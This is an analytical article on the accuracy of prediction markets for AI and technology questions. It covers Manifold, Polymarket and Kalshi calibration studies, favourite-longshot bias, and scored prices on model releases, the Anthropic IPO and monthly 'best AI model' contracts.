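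Another possible cause is the probability at which markets open. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined a large sample of Manifold markets on events outside their creators' own lives, and found that 90% of those created by their main comparison group had opened at the default of 50%. A market still at 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. That is a skill score of −0.08 in the ChatGPT topic, where 36.6% of markets resolved yes, and −0.36 in AI safety, where 24.4% did. Safety markets therefore had to improve more in their first three days to reach the same skill score. Three days before resolution, the two topics were almost level, at 0.671 and 0.656.

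Base rates don't explain the low early skill for "llms", which had practically the same base rate as "openai" but half its early skill. Nor do they explain the results for mathematics, which also had an ordinary base rate but still lagged three days before resolution, with a skill of only 0.394. Expertium had expected mathematics to be the most predictable topic. But it is uncertain when somebody will prove a theorem, and a proof can arrive without warning. Competition mathematics, a separate tag, had similar scores (0.089 early and 0.412 late). The study doesn't show how many of the markets under either tag were about AI.

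### Early prices on distant questions

Expertium found that a few days after opening, prices on markets that went on to last a year carried almost no information beyond the base rate. This matters most to anyone looking up a forecast of AI capabilities years ahead. The longer a market lasted, the lower its skill was early on and the higher it was near the end. The post pools all topics and has no separate curves for AI.

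Expertium was puzzled that the gap between early and late skill grows as markets get longer. The timing of the three prices partly explains this. In a seven-day market, they come from day 3, day 3.5 and day 4, so they can hardly differ. In a year-long market, they come from day 3, day 182 and day 362. By day 362, a question about whether something will happen before the end of the year is nearly settled, since an event that has not happened in 362 days is unlikely to happen in the next three.

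Markets that gave no information beyond the base rate still showed a little skill, because nobody knows the base rate in advance. Their traders had estimated roughly what share of the events would happen, but could not yet tell which ones.

A much larger study covered about one million resolved questions on Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. According to its abstract, as quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although there were systematic errors in some important areas. The abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that this calibration "emerges early, when information is scarce". Neither abstract has a figure for AI, so these results don't necessarily contradict the finding above.

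But early prices can be well calibrated without showing any skill, which is why Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to the study's focus on calibration. Expertium and the larger study disagree on one point. Expertium found that early prices on Manifold were too high on average, but the larger study pools four platforms, which could hide a bias on one of them.

### How much trading is enough?

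Across all topics, Manifold's accuracy improved as total trading rose from about 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the improvement coming by 1,000. Expertium found no further improvement above 10,000, and the early and midpoint prices of the most heavily traded markets were less accurate.

Election markets scored rather well, which doesn't support Claude Opus 5's suggestion that the biggest markets might be about elections and World Cups, which are hard to predict. A commenter proposed instead that entertaining questions attract more trading and happen to be less predictable. Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, high trading volume doesn't make a forecast worse and is often a sign of a hard question.

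Prices in barely traded markets were only slightly better than the base rate. As a rule of thumb, Expertium suggests looking for markets that run for at least 20 days and have at least 350 mana in trading volume. This is hard to apply to new markets because the study used each market's final volume, which a reader can't know when the market is three days old.

The typical Manifold market on an outside event has enough trading to get most of the improvement that trading brings. In the main comparison group of Chen and colleagues, the median market had 12 traders besides its creator, who together spent 1,542 mana on shares. According to Manifold's *Calibration* page, calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. Many markets have fewer traders than that. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), more than half of the questions that resolved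 in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters.

Prices are also easy to move in thin markets. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers placed random trades on Manifold and found that the trades still affected prices weeks later, especially in markets with few traders and little volume. One careless bet may therefore distort the price in an AI market with five traders for weeks.

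### Manifold's overall score

Manifold reports a Brier score of 0.174 for the whole site. To calculate it, the company samples 2% of all past trades every hour, counting only those on resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. It then compares the average price during each trade with the outcome. The sample contains about 90,000 trades.

The score is not specific to AI, and it falls between the early and midpoint scores for the "ai" topic only by a coincidence of how the scores are calculated. It weights every trade equally, so a market with 2,000 trades counts a hundred times as much as one with 20. A price that stays unchanged for a month adds nothing to the score for that month, while a wild bet counts as a trade even if somebody corrects it within a minute. Manifold notes that, because such bets count, its markets may be more accurate than the score suggests.

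Any accuracy figure for the whole site also depends on its mix of questions. Many Manifold markets are about their creators' own lives, such as whether they will lift weights today. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 markets of this kind and found that they resolved yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied. For markets on outside events, which include technology releases, the gap was 0.9 points. AI markets mostly belong to the second group, so the larger gap in personal markets is no reason to distrust them.

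### Manifold and Metaculus on the same questions

One direct comparison of Manifold and Metaculus covers 64 yes-or-no questions from early in Manifold's history, which an automated account had copied from Metaculus. A Metaculus employee averaged the Brier scores, where lower is better, over the time each question was open on both sites. Manifold scored 0.107 and Metaculus 0.084. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions, a lead too large to attribute to chance if the questions were independent.

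The questions were not independent or specifically about AI, and many concerned the war in Ukraine. The person running the account had picked them by personal preference, favouring that war and a Metaculus category on effective altruism. All were written for Metaculus, where they drew far more forecasters, and some of the Manifold copies probably had fewer than ten trades. The result may be due more to the lack of traders than to the use of play money. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes Manifold's Brier scores as comparable to those of Metaculus but slightly worse.

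A larger comparison of matched markets found smaller differences between platforms. In *Calibration City*, the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto reports linking 931 markets on the same questions across Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket. A month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 percentage points of the correct answer. Kalshi led by a few percent and Manifold ranked low, but no platform won on every subject, and Metaculus did best on science. The report has no separate result for AI. One of the project's donors had asked for one, but warned that the AI questions that matter most may take too long to resolve for short, closed markets to be good evidence about them.

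## How accurate are real-money prices on technology and AI?

Researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, but they rarely report results for AI. The closest evidence usually comes from a "technology" category that mixes AI with other subjects. A search in December 2026 found no large calibration study with a separate figure for AI contracts, although narrower work covers particular series, such as the monthly "best AI model" markets.

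### Technology on Polymarket

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) contains the most detailed figures, calculated from 588 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and March 2026. Technology makes up about 1% of that trading, with 4,308 contracts in 1,016 events and $260 million of purchases. By the end of March 2026, 3,656 of the contracts had resolved.

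The study measures what buyers would have earned by holding every purchase until resolution. If a contract costs p dollars and pays y (one dollar or nothing), the return is (y − p) / p. Someone who pays 8 cents makes 1,150% if the event happens and loses 100% if it doesn't. If prices matched the true probabilities, these gains and losses would roughly cancel at every price. With a favourite-longshot bias, buyers lose on longshots (here, purchases below 10 cents) and gain on favourites (90 cents or more). Buying No at 95 cents on an unlikely event also counts as buying a favourite.

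The table shows average returns before fees, first with every contract counted equally and then with every dollar counted equally.

| Polymarket category | Longshots, by contract | Longshots, by dollar | Favourites, by contract | Favourites, by dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tech** | −20.7% | −18.9% | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.6% | +0.5% |
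| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.5% | +0.0% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.1% | +1.8% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.2% | +0.1% |

Technology contracts show the traditional bias, in which longshots lose money and favourites make money, whether contracts or dollars count equally. The evidence is stronger for favourites, because both intervals for their returns lie above zero. For longshots, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.6% to a loss of 35.7% when contracts count equally. When dollars count equally, it includes zero, running from a loss of 42.3% to a gain of 4.5%.

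The longshot result may also depend on which contracts had resolved when the data ended. Across all of Polymarket, longshots lost 6.3% on average with contracts counted equally, but they gained 30.7% among contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data ended. With dollars counted equally, longshots lost money in both samples. Grouping related contracts by event also turns the average loss into a gain. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not repeat the 90-day check for technology, where almost a tenth of the money was in contracts that had not yet resolved.

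### What does a price of 5% mean?

If people who buy at 5 cents lose 20.7% on average, the events happen about 5% × (1 − 0.207) ≈ 4% of the time, so the price is too high by about one percentage point, not 20.7. The ends of the 95% interval for the loss would give frequencies of 3.2% and 4.7%. At a price of 1 cent, the same percentage loss would mean an error of about a fifth of a point.

Among favourites, a gain of 0.8% on contracts that cost 95 cents means the events happen about 95.8% of the time. The bias therefore looks much larger in returns among longshots than among favourites, although the errors in probability are similar.

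The 4% is only a rule of thumb, because the average loss covers all prices below 10 cents, and most longshot trading is at the bottom of that range. Across Polymarket, the average longshot purchase cost 1.17 cents. At that price, an error of 0.23 percentage points produced a 19% loss.

Unlikely events can happen more often than their prices implied even when contracts on them lose money on average. Suppose 100 contracts cost 1 cent each and none pays out, while another 100 cost 8 cents each and ten pay out $1. The first group loses 100% and the second gains 25%, so the average return is −37.5%. But prices were one percentage point too high in the first group and two points too low in the second, so on average they were half a point too low. Counting contracts equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots across Polymarket lost 6.3% on average but paid out 0.24 points more often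 than their prices implied. They don't report how far prices were from payout rates for technology contracts.

Some of the loss also comes from the gap between buying and selling prices. If the highest bid is 4 cents and the lowest asking price is 6, Polymarket displays 5%. Even if 5% is exactly right, anyone who buys at 6 cents will lose 17% on average. Across the exchange, with contracts counted equally, longshot buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31.2%, while those who posted their own offer and waited lost 3.5%. A reader who only looks at the displayed probability should therefore adjust it by less than the buyers' losses suggest.

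Heavy trading does not guarantee a better longshot price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted longshot purchases into four groups by how heavily the contract had already been traded. Purchases in the most heavily traded group lost 28.7 cents per dollar, while those in the other three lost between 4 and 7 cents.

The difference between 4% and 5% is unimportant for most purposes, but the errors were larger in the middle of the price range. Across Polymarket, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Most categories had roughly this pattern, and if technology does too, a price of 62 cents is better read as a probability of nearly 70%.

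A single upset is weak evidence of whether low prices are accurate. In August 2026, a candidate whom Kalshi's traders had put at 95% lost, and Fortune (2026) quoted one of the exchange's founders as replying that "5% is not 0%". That is true, and if the prices are accurate, about one such favourite in twenty will lose. Distinguishing a true rate of 4% from 5% takes about 1,900 independent contracts at that price, which is enough to make the difference twice the sampling error. Polymarket had 3,647 resolved technology contracts with longshot purchases, but they were spread over all prices below 10 cents, and many shared an event.

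### Why might unlikely events stay overpriced?

This may be because betting against them ties up a lot of money for a small profit. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, published in June 2026, reports that Polymarket put the chance of a quantum computer deriving the private key of a Bitcoin address at 3% by the end of 2026 and 16% by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said these timeframes were probably too optimistic, though some specialists think it could happen within a few years.

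A trader who thought the true chance for 2026 was 1% could have bought No for 97 cents. The expected profit would have been about 2% over seven months, or less than 4% a year. Unless the exchange paid interest on the money, a savings account might have been almost as good, so the trader would have had little reason to push the price of Yes down. The same reasoning applies to AI contracts with distant deadlines.

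Economists have used this argument to explain why longshots were overpriced on InTrade, an older exchange, where the bias appeared in contracts far from closing. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not find smaller losses in events where Polymarket's rules let traders tie up less cash. This is evidence against the explanation, although it comes from comparing different events.

### Kalshi's longshots

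The bias also appears on Kalshi. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before closing. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The pattern held across many categories but seemed to be weakening.

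A 60% loss at 5 cents would mean the events happened only 2% of the time. The two studies sampled prices differently, so this doesn't show that Kalshi's prices are much worse than Polymarket's. Bürgi and colleagues took one price per contract per day, all close to the end, when many contracts cost a cent or two and are almost certain to fail. They also allowed for fees. Kalshi then charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. On a 5-cent contract, this is a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the price, before rounding up.

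### Prices far from resolution

AI forecasts are often most useful months ahead, when prices tend to be too close to 50%. A recalibration slope above 1 is the sign of this, and these are the slopes that Le found on Kalshi:

| Kalshi topic | Last hour | 1 to 2 days ahead | 1 week to 1 month ahead | More than 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
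| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

In all six topics, the slope is higher more than a month ahead than in the last hour. The size of the change varies a lot, partly because of noise. Le attributed about half of the variation in slopes to estimation error, after accounting for trades on the same event sharing an outcome.

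The table does not include technology. Le classified Polymarket's contracts by their titles, and technology launches fell into an "other" group with celebrity events and internet memes. This group held 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts, but Le did not estimate a slope for it.

Adjusting AI prices with another topic's slope would be little better than guessing. If an AI contract is priced at 20% with more than a month left before it closes, the sports slope would change this to 8%, the crypto slope to 13%, and the entertainment slope to 21%, ignoring any general tilt towards yes or no. Le also found that the statistical model did poorly at predicting the slopes of a topic left out of the data.

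*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis covering 188,509 resolved Polymarket contracts, supports the general finding on lead time. It reports a favourite-longshot bias in every subject area that grows with the time left until resolution. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no such bias in sports, but they looked at returns on very low and very high prices, while the thesis fits a slope to daily prices. The thesis reports a skill score of 0.398 overall, ranging from 0.264 for sports to 0.565 for politics. Its abstract gives no score for technology.

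Technology prices could be poorly calibrated and still useful, as political prices were in Le's Kalshi data. Politics was by far the worst-calibrated topic, with an average gap of 11.7 percentage points between prices and how often events happened, yet it had the best Brier score, 0.119. Political prices were too close to 50%, but they separated likely events from unlikely ones very well.

### Brier scores for science, technology and health

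The only Brier scores found for real-money prices in a category close to AI come from Brier.fyi, a sister project of Calibration City. It identified 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets with close counterparts on other platforms, and scored the price halfway through each market's life. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) quotes the results by topic. The market counts below are approximate because the source gives them as percentages.

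| Topic | Polymarket markets | Polymarket Brier | Kalshi markets | Kalshi Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 158 | 0.163 | 90 | 0.161 |
| Economy | 18 | 0.125 | 13 | 0.073 |
| Sports | 28 | 0.252 | 22 | 0.336 |
| **Science, technology, health** | 28 | 0.103 | 37 | 0.192 |
| Other | 26 | 0.173 | 22 | 0.300 |

Science, technology and health was Polymarket's most accurate topic and Kalshi's third most accurate. The gap between the exchanges could easily be due to chance, even though it looks large. If one event priced at 90% had not happened, Polymarket's average score over 28 markets would have been worse by 0.029, and three such reversals would have almost closed the gap. The two exchanges' markets may also have been about different events, since a market's counterpart was not necessarily on the other exchange.

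It is unclear how much skill the scores represent, because Servan-Schreiber doesn't give the share of markets that resolved yes. Forecasting that share for every market would have matched Polymarket's 0.103 if about 12% of its markets resolved yes, and Kalshi's 0.192 if about 26% did. The category also includes health, and there is no separate figure for AI.

Hypermind, which published the comparison, is a play-money market with small cash prizes, so it has an interest in showing that accurate forecasts don't require real stakes. Its overall Brier score was 0.119, against 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after adjusting both to Hypermind's mix of topics. Given the small samples and different questions, Servan-Schreiber concluded only that the three were probably in the same range. Just 4% of Hypermind's markets were about science, technology or health, so the overall comparison has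 little bearing on AI.

Servan-Schreiber's calibration figures for whole exchanges have a similar problem. Across 347,373 Kalshi markets, the average gap between the price and how often the event happened was only 1.6 percentage points. But 88% of those markets were priced between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Most of these were short, recurring contracts designed to be close to a coin toss. Good calibration on them is weak evidence that the price of a contract on next year's AI models is accurate.

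### Contracts about AI

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. This dataset could help measure the accuracy of real-money prices, but the paper scored only the forecasts of six language models. On up to 95 science and technology questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.159 and 0.190. The models saw only the question, with no access to news.

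Traders who can read the news should do better, but Li and colleagues did not score Polymarket's prices on the same questions, which they list as a limitation. Brier.fyi's figure of 0.103 covers other questions, so it can't be used for this comparison. Someone could now score the prices on these 95 questions, although not all of them will be about AI.

Some contracts are also unclear. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026. The published rule did not name a leaderboard, and several plausible ones exist. A price of 5% on such a contract may include the chance that Kalshi uses an unexpected ranking.

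## How well did markets foresee model releases and company events?

To judge whether traders foresaw GPT-5's release or Anthropic's stock market listing, one has to compare each contract's price before the event with what happened, ideally using prices from fixed times such as 30 days, 7 days and 1 day ahead. Averages over thousands of technology contracts don't show this. Old prices are harder to find than results, and searches in December 2026 found no contract on a model release or company event with prices for all three times. The prices below come from Polymarket's own pages, saved copies of its data, and news reports.

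### How a set of deadlines implies a timetable

Polymarket usually splits a question like "When will this model come out?" into several contracts, one for each deadline. Suppose a contract for release by the end of June costs 20 cents, by the end of July 45 cents, and by the end of August 70 cents. The first price implies a 20% chance of release by the end of June. The differences between prices imply a 25% chance of release in July and 25% in August, which leaves 30% for later or never.

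The same prices also imply what traders should expect if a deadline passes without a release:

chance of release in the next period = (later price − earlier price) / (1 − earlier price)

If the model isn't out by the end of June, the chance of a July release is (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 31%. If it isn't out by the end of July, the chance of an August release is (0.70 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 45%.

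Now suppose the model comes out in August. The June and July contracts resolve no, the August contract resolves yes, and their Brier scores are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.09. If the model had come out in June, all three would have resolved yes, with scores of 0.64, 0.30 and 0.09. Because one release date settles all three contracts, it makes more sense to treat them as a single forecast of that date and score it with CRPS.

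Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, is a real example. The table shows prices from Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* after the company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and before it began presenting to investors in the week of 9 November. The shares started trading on 19 November (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*). The table leaves out some deadlines and assumes that the first day of trading settled the contracts.

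| Deadline | Price | Chance of listing since the previous row | Same, if not yet listed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.01 |
| 19 November | 23% | 14% | 15% | 0.59 |
| 20 November | 42% | 19% | 25% | 0.34 |
| 25 November | 57% | 15% | 26% | 0.18 |
| 30 November | 63% | 6% | 14% | 0.14 |
| 31 December | 68% | 5% | 14% | 0.10 |

This was a rather good forecast. Traders thought 20 November was the most likely day, followed by 19 November. Yet the 19 November contract has a terrible Brier score, because traders gave that day only a 14% chance. A single contract's score can mislead in either direction, since the 18 November contract alone would make the same traders look excellent.

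The day-by-day prices are also less precise than they look. The contracts for deadlines of 23 and 24 November were both priced at 49%, which implies no chance of a listing on the 24th. On the 23 November contract, Yes cost 62 cents and No cost 65, so nobody could trade near 49 cents, and the total volume was only about $13,000.

### Release dates

People had been betting on GPT-5's release for about a year or more when OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, lists an early contract with a September 2024 deadline as resolved no, but has no price history for it. A Manifold market, *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), stood at 19% at some point in the six weeks before its deadline and resolved no. In the week of the release, Polymarket gave a 75% chance that GPT-5 would be out by Sunday, 10 August. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open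 AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) attributed the rising price to a podcast appearance and posts by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to press leaks.

A company can affect how a market resolves by choosing a model's name as well as its release date. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, the August contract required a model that was open to the general public, although an open beta or a rolling waitlist was enough. The model also had to be called GPT-5 or be recognized as the successor to GPT-4, and a product labelled GPT-4.5 would not count. OpenAI had released a GPT-4.5 that February. If it had called that model GPT-5, traders who expected a summer release would have been wrong by months without misjudging the technology.

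Of all the releases, GPT-5.5 has the best record of market prices, though it covers only the week before OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026. A week earlier, the contract for release by that day stood at 64% (Miller, 2026, *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*). The price was about 87% a day before it reached 99.6% (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release Sets New Market Expectations*). The 30 April contract had been at 89%, apparently also a week before the release. If so, the 64% and 89% prices implied a 69% chance of release by 30 April if OpenAI missed the 23rd.

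Much of the late rise followed a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Prices may also become more accurate before a release because some traders have inside knowledge. The Information reported this suspicion after four accounts made over $13,000 betting on the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Prices set months ahead were less useful. In late December 2025, bettors gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*, an issue of the newsletter The Deep View. It evidently did not launch by then, since *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported that the highest-numbered OpenAI models on a coding leaderboard in late August were still from the GPT-5.6 series. The 49% price therefore has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

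Markets on Google's releases attracted more money, but their price history is less complete. Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?* lists eight contracts with a combined volume of $16.4 million, the most found for any release, but gives no past prices. For Gemini 3.5, PolyPulse's *Gemini 3.5 released by June 30?* shows a 32.5% chance with 110 days to go, and Orrery's *The market moved* shows 92% at some later date. Another Orrery page shows a contract with a July deadline jumping from 24.5% to 86% within a day, although its total volume was only $17,800.

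The results of the Gemini 3.5 contracts are missing and risky to guess. Google DeepMind struggled to get Gemini 3.5 Pro to meet its internal performance targets, according to 商傳媒, and the model was late. But under a rule like the one for Gemini 3.0, a smaller model with 3.5 in its name might have been enough for the contracts to resolve yes. No usable prices were found for xAI's Grok 5 or for DeepSeek's successor to its reasoning model R1.

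### Listings and chief executives

A company also decides when to go public, although it needs regulatory clearance and willing investors. Traders forecast Anthropic's IPO well. *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that Kalshi's prices in mid-September 2026 strongly favored Anthropic to go public before OpenAI. On 19 October, a month before Anthropic's shares began trading, Kalshi traders put the chance that it would announce an IPO by the end of the year at 75%, and it was the only one of 23 companies above 50% (EconoTimes, *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%*, 2026).

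Kalshi had another contract on whether Anthropic would announce an IPO by 1 November. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported that the price implied little chance of this for much of October. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. If a public filing counted as an announcement under Kalshi's rule, this was one of the worst misses in the record. If the rule required more, such as a price or a first day of trading, the traders were right. The records found do not include the settlement.

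The market on OpenAI listing its shares in 2026 has not yet resolved. Bettors put the chance at 33% when Kubinec wrote, and a page saved by Struct shows about 49% in June. A contract on a listing by 30 June had fallen to about zero by the middle of that month, and it resolved no.

Sudden leadership changes are harder to foresee. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026. Within five days, prices on Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* implied a 5.8% chance that he would return by the end of November, 10.8% by the end of December, and 31% by the end of 2027. The board reinstated him on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.89, 0.80 and 0.48.

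Traders knew that employees, former employees and shareholders had signed an open letter asking for Huang's return. They also knew that US officials suspected a woman in one of the reported affairs of ties to Chinese intelligence, which looked like a serious obstacle. One famous precedent was Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within five days of the board removing him on 17 November 2023, after most of the staff threatened to leave. One case does not establish a base rate, but it might have justified a price above 6%. No dated prices turned up for Altman's removal or return, so we can't compare how traders handled the two cases.

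### Outcomes that others decide

Polymarket traders bet on how investors would value Anthropic at the close of its first day of trading. A month before the listing, they put the chance of a value above $1.5 trillion at 89.6%. By the morning of the listing, that had fallen to 28%. The chance of a value between $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion had risen from 8% to 62%, with 22 points of that rise coming in the last day.

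Duprey attributes most of the drop to how Polymarket counts shares. The contract uses only shares already outstanding, which were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. Including shares that could still be created, for example when employees use stock options, gives about $1.5 trillion, the kind of figure valuation headlines often use. For the contract to settle above $1.5 trillion, the stock had to rise 36% in one session. Many traders may therefore have correctly predicted what investors would pay but misunderstood which number the contract used. The records found don't include the closing value, so neither price can be scored.

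Government actions can also determine how a contract resolves. Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of US export controls. A page saved by Struct shows a 7% chance that US customers would have the model back by 15 June. Anthropic restored it on 1 July, so the low price was right. Contracts on court rulings and new laws are mostly unresolved. By late 2025, the price of a New York Times victory in its lawsuit against OpenAI had been rising and the price of an AI law from Congress had been falling, but the accuracy of those prices can't be judged until the contracts resolve.

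A company's leaderboard position depends on how its rivals perform and, on Arena, on users' votes. On 28 August 2025, Kalshi gave Google a 58% chance of having the best model at the end of the year and Polymarket gave it 66%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). OpenAI was second on both, at 19% and 16%. Google led the leaderboard at the end of November and again at the end of January, so it was almost certainly first at the end of December too.

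### Eleven prices with known results

The table below includes every contract found with a roughly dated price and a reasonably certain result, limited to one deadline per event on each platform. Choosing the most traded contracts would have been a cleaner rule, but the biggest ones had no recoverable prices. Times are counted back from the event if it happened, and from the deadline if it didn't.

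| Contract | Price | Time ahead | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 by 31 July 2025 (Manifold) | 19% | under 6 weeks | No | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 (Polymarket) | 75% | a few days | Yes | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 (Polymarket) | 64%, then 87% | 7 days, then 1 day | Yes | 0.13, then 0.02 |
| GPT-6 by 30 June 2026 (platform not given) | 49% | 6 months | No | 0.24 |
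| OpenAI IPO by 30 June 2026 (Polymarket) | about 0% | about 2 weeks | No | 0.00 |
| Anthropic IPO announcement in 2026 (Kalshi) | 75% | up to 31 days | Yes | 0.06 |
| Anthropic IPO by 30 November 2026 (Polymarket) | 63% | 10 to 24 days | Yes | 0.14 |
| Huang back at Nvidia by 30 November 2026 (Polymarket) | 5.8% | 6 to 11 days | Yes | 0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5 restored by 15 June 2026 (Polymarket) | 7% | up to 3 days | No | 0.00 |
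| Google has best model at end of 2025 (Kalshi) | 58% | 4 months | Yes | 0.18 |
| Google has best model at end of 2025 (Polymarket) | 66% | 4 months | Yes | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.17, using the earlier price for GPT-5.5. Seven of the eleven questions resolved yes, and forecasting 64% for every question would have scored 0.23, so the skill score is about 0.27. Ten of the eleven prices were on the right side of 50%, though the GPT-6 price was barely so.

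These averages depend heavily on which contracts are included. Huang's return accounts for almost half of the total error, and without it the average falls from 0.17 to 0.10. Replacing Anthropic's 30 November deadline with 19 November would raise the average to 0.21. The prices are also on record mostly because a journalist found them interesting enough to report, often just after they had moved, so the table is not a representative sample of all such contracts.

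Leaving out Huang, the average is about 0.10 both for the seven contracts that depended on a company's decision and for the three that depended on export controls or a leaderboard. Traders might be expected to do better on the first group, because companies drop hints before they announce things. With so few cases and such different lead times, the averages could easily hide a real difference.

### The monthly "best AI model" contracts

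Since at least January 2025, Polymarket has run markets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. They are the longest-running repeated test of AI forecasts with real money and, in principle, the easiest to score.

The rule refers to the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In 2025, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score at noon Eastern Time on the last day of the month, with "style control" off. Style control adjusts the scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer better. If two models had the same score, the company that came first alphabetically won, so Google would beat OpenAI or xAI. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* shows that the rule had changed by June 2026. Leaderboard rank then decided the winner, with ties broken first by unrounded score and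 then by alphabetical order.

Details like these can decide the outcome in a close month. Polymarket also ran a version with style control on, listed in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, which could have a different winner. According to PYMNTS, Kalshi counted a tie as a no, so a tie between Google and OpenAI would have paid Google's backers on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

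The contest for top AI model was close in August 2025, and Google won. After GPT-5 came out, bettors misread a ranking site that seemed to favour it. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) reports that Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed the mistake, bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini, and made $10,000 within hours. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that some of the leading traders had bought OpenAI at average prices between 16 and 52 cents.

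The recovered record doesn't show how often the favourite 30 days ahead went on to win, because no month has both a price from about that time and an official result.

| Month | Prices recovered | Official winner |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Google 83%, OpenAI 13% (28 days ahead) | not recovered |
| August 2025 | none dated | Google |
| October 2025 | none | Google |
| November 2025 | none | Google |
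| January 2026 | none | Google |
| March 2026 | Google 74% (3 months ahead) | not recovered |
| June 2026 | Google 65% (6 months ahead), 31.5% (66 days ahead); Anthropic 90% (about 2 weeks ahead) | not recovered |
| October 2026 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23% (18 days ahead) | not recovered |

The January 2025 prices come from a post by Mousterou (2025), and those for October 2026 from 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. Kubinec gives the long-range prices for March and June 2026. A saved copy of the March event, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, shows Google at 79% on an unknown date. The other winners are in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* and Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*

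Google won all four of those months, so even a perfect record for the favourites would prove little. Anyone who backed the company already in the lead would probably have done just as well. To show skill, traders would have to predict a change of leader.

The June 2026 contracts come closest to such a test. Google was the favourite at 65% in December, but its price had fallen to 31.5% by 25 April (Miller, 2026, *Google's New TPU Chips and the Competitive AI Landscape*). In mid-June, an Anthropic model led the leaderboard, and the price for the company to lead at the end of the month was 90%. If Anthropic still led at the end of June, the December price for Google has a Brier score of 0.42. Traders changed their minds at least two months before the deadline, but without daily prices it is unclear whether they did so before or after Anthropic took the lead.

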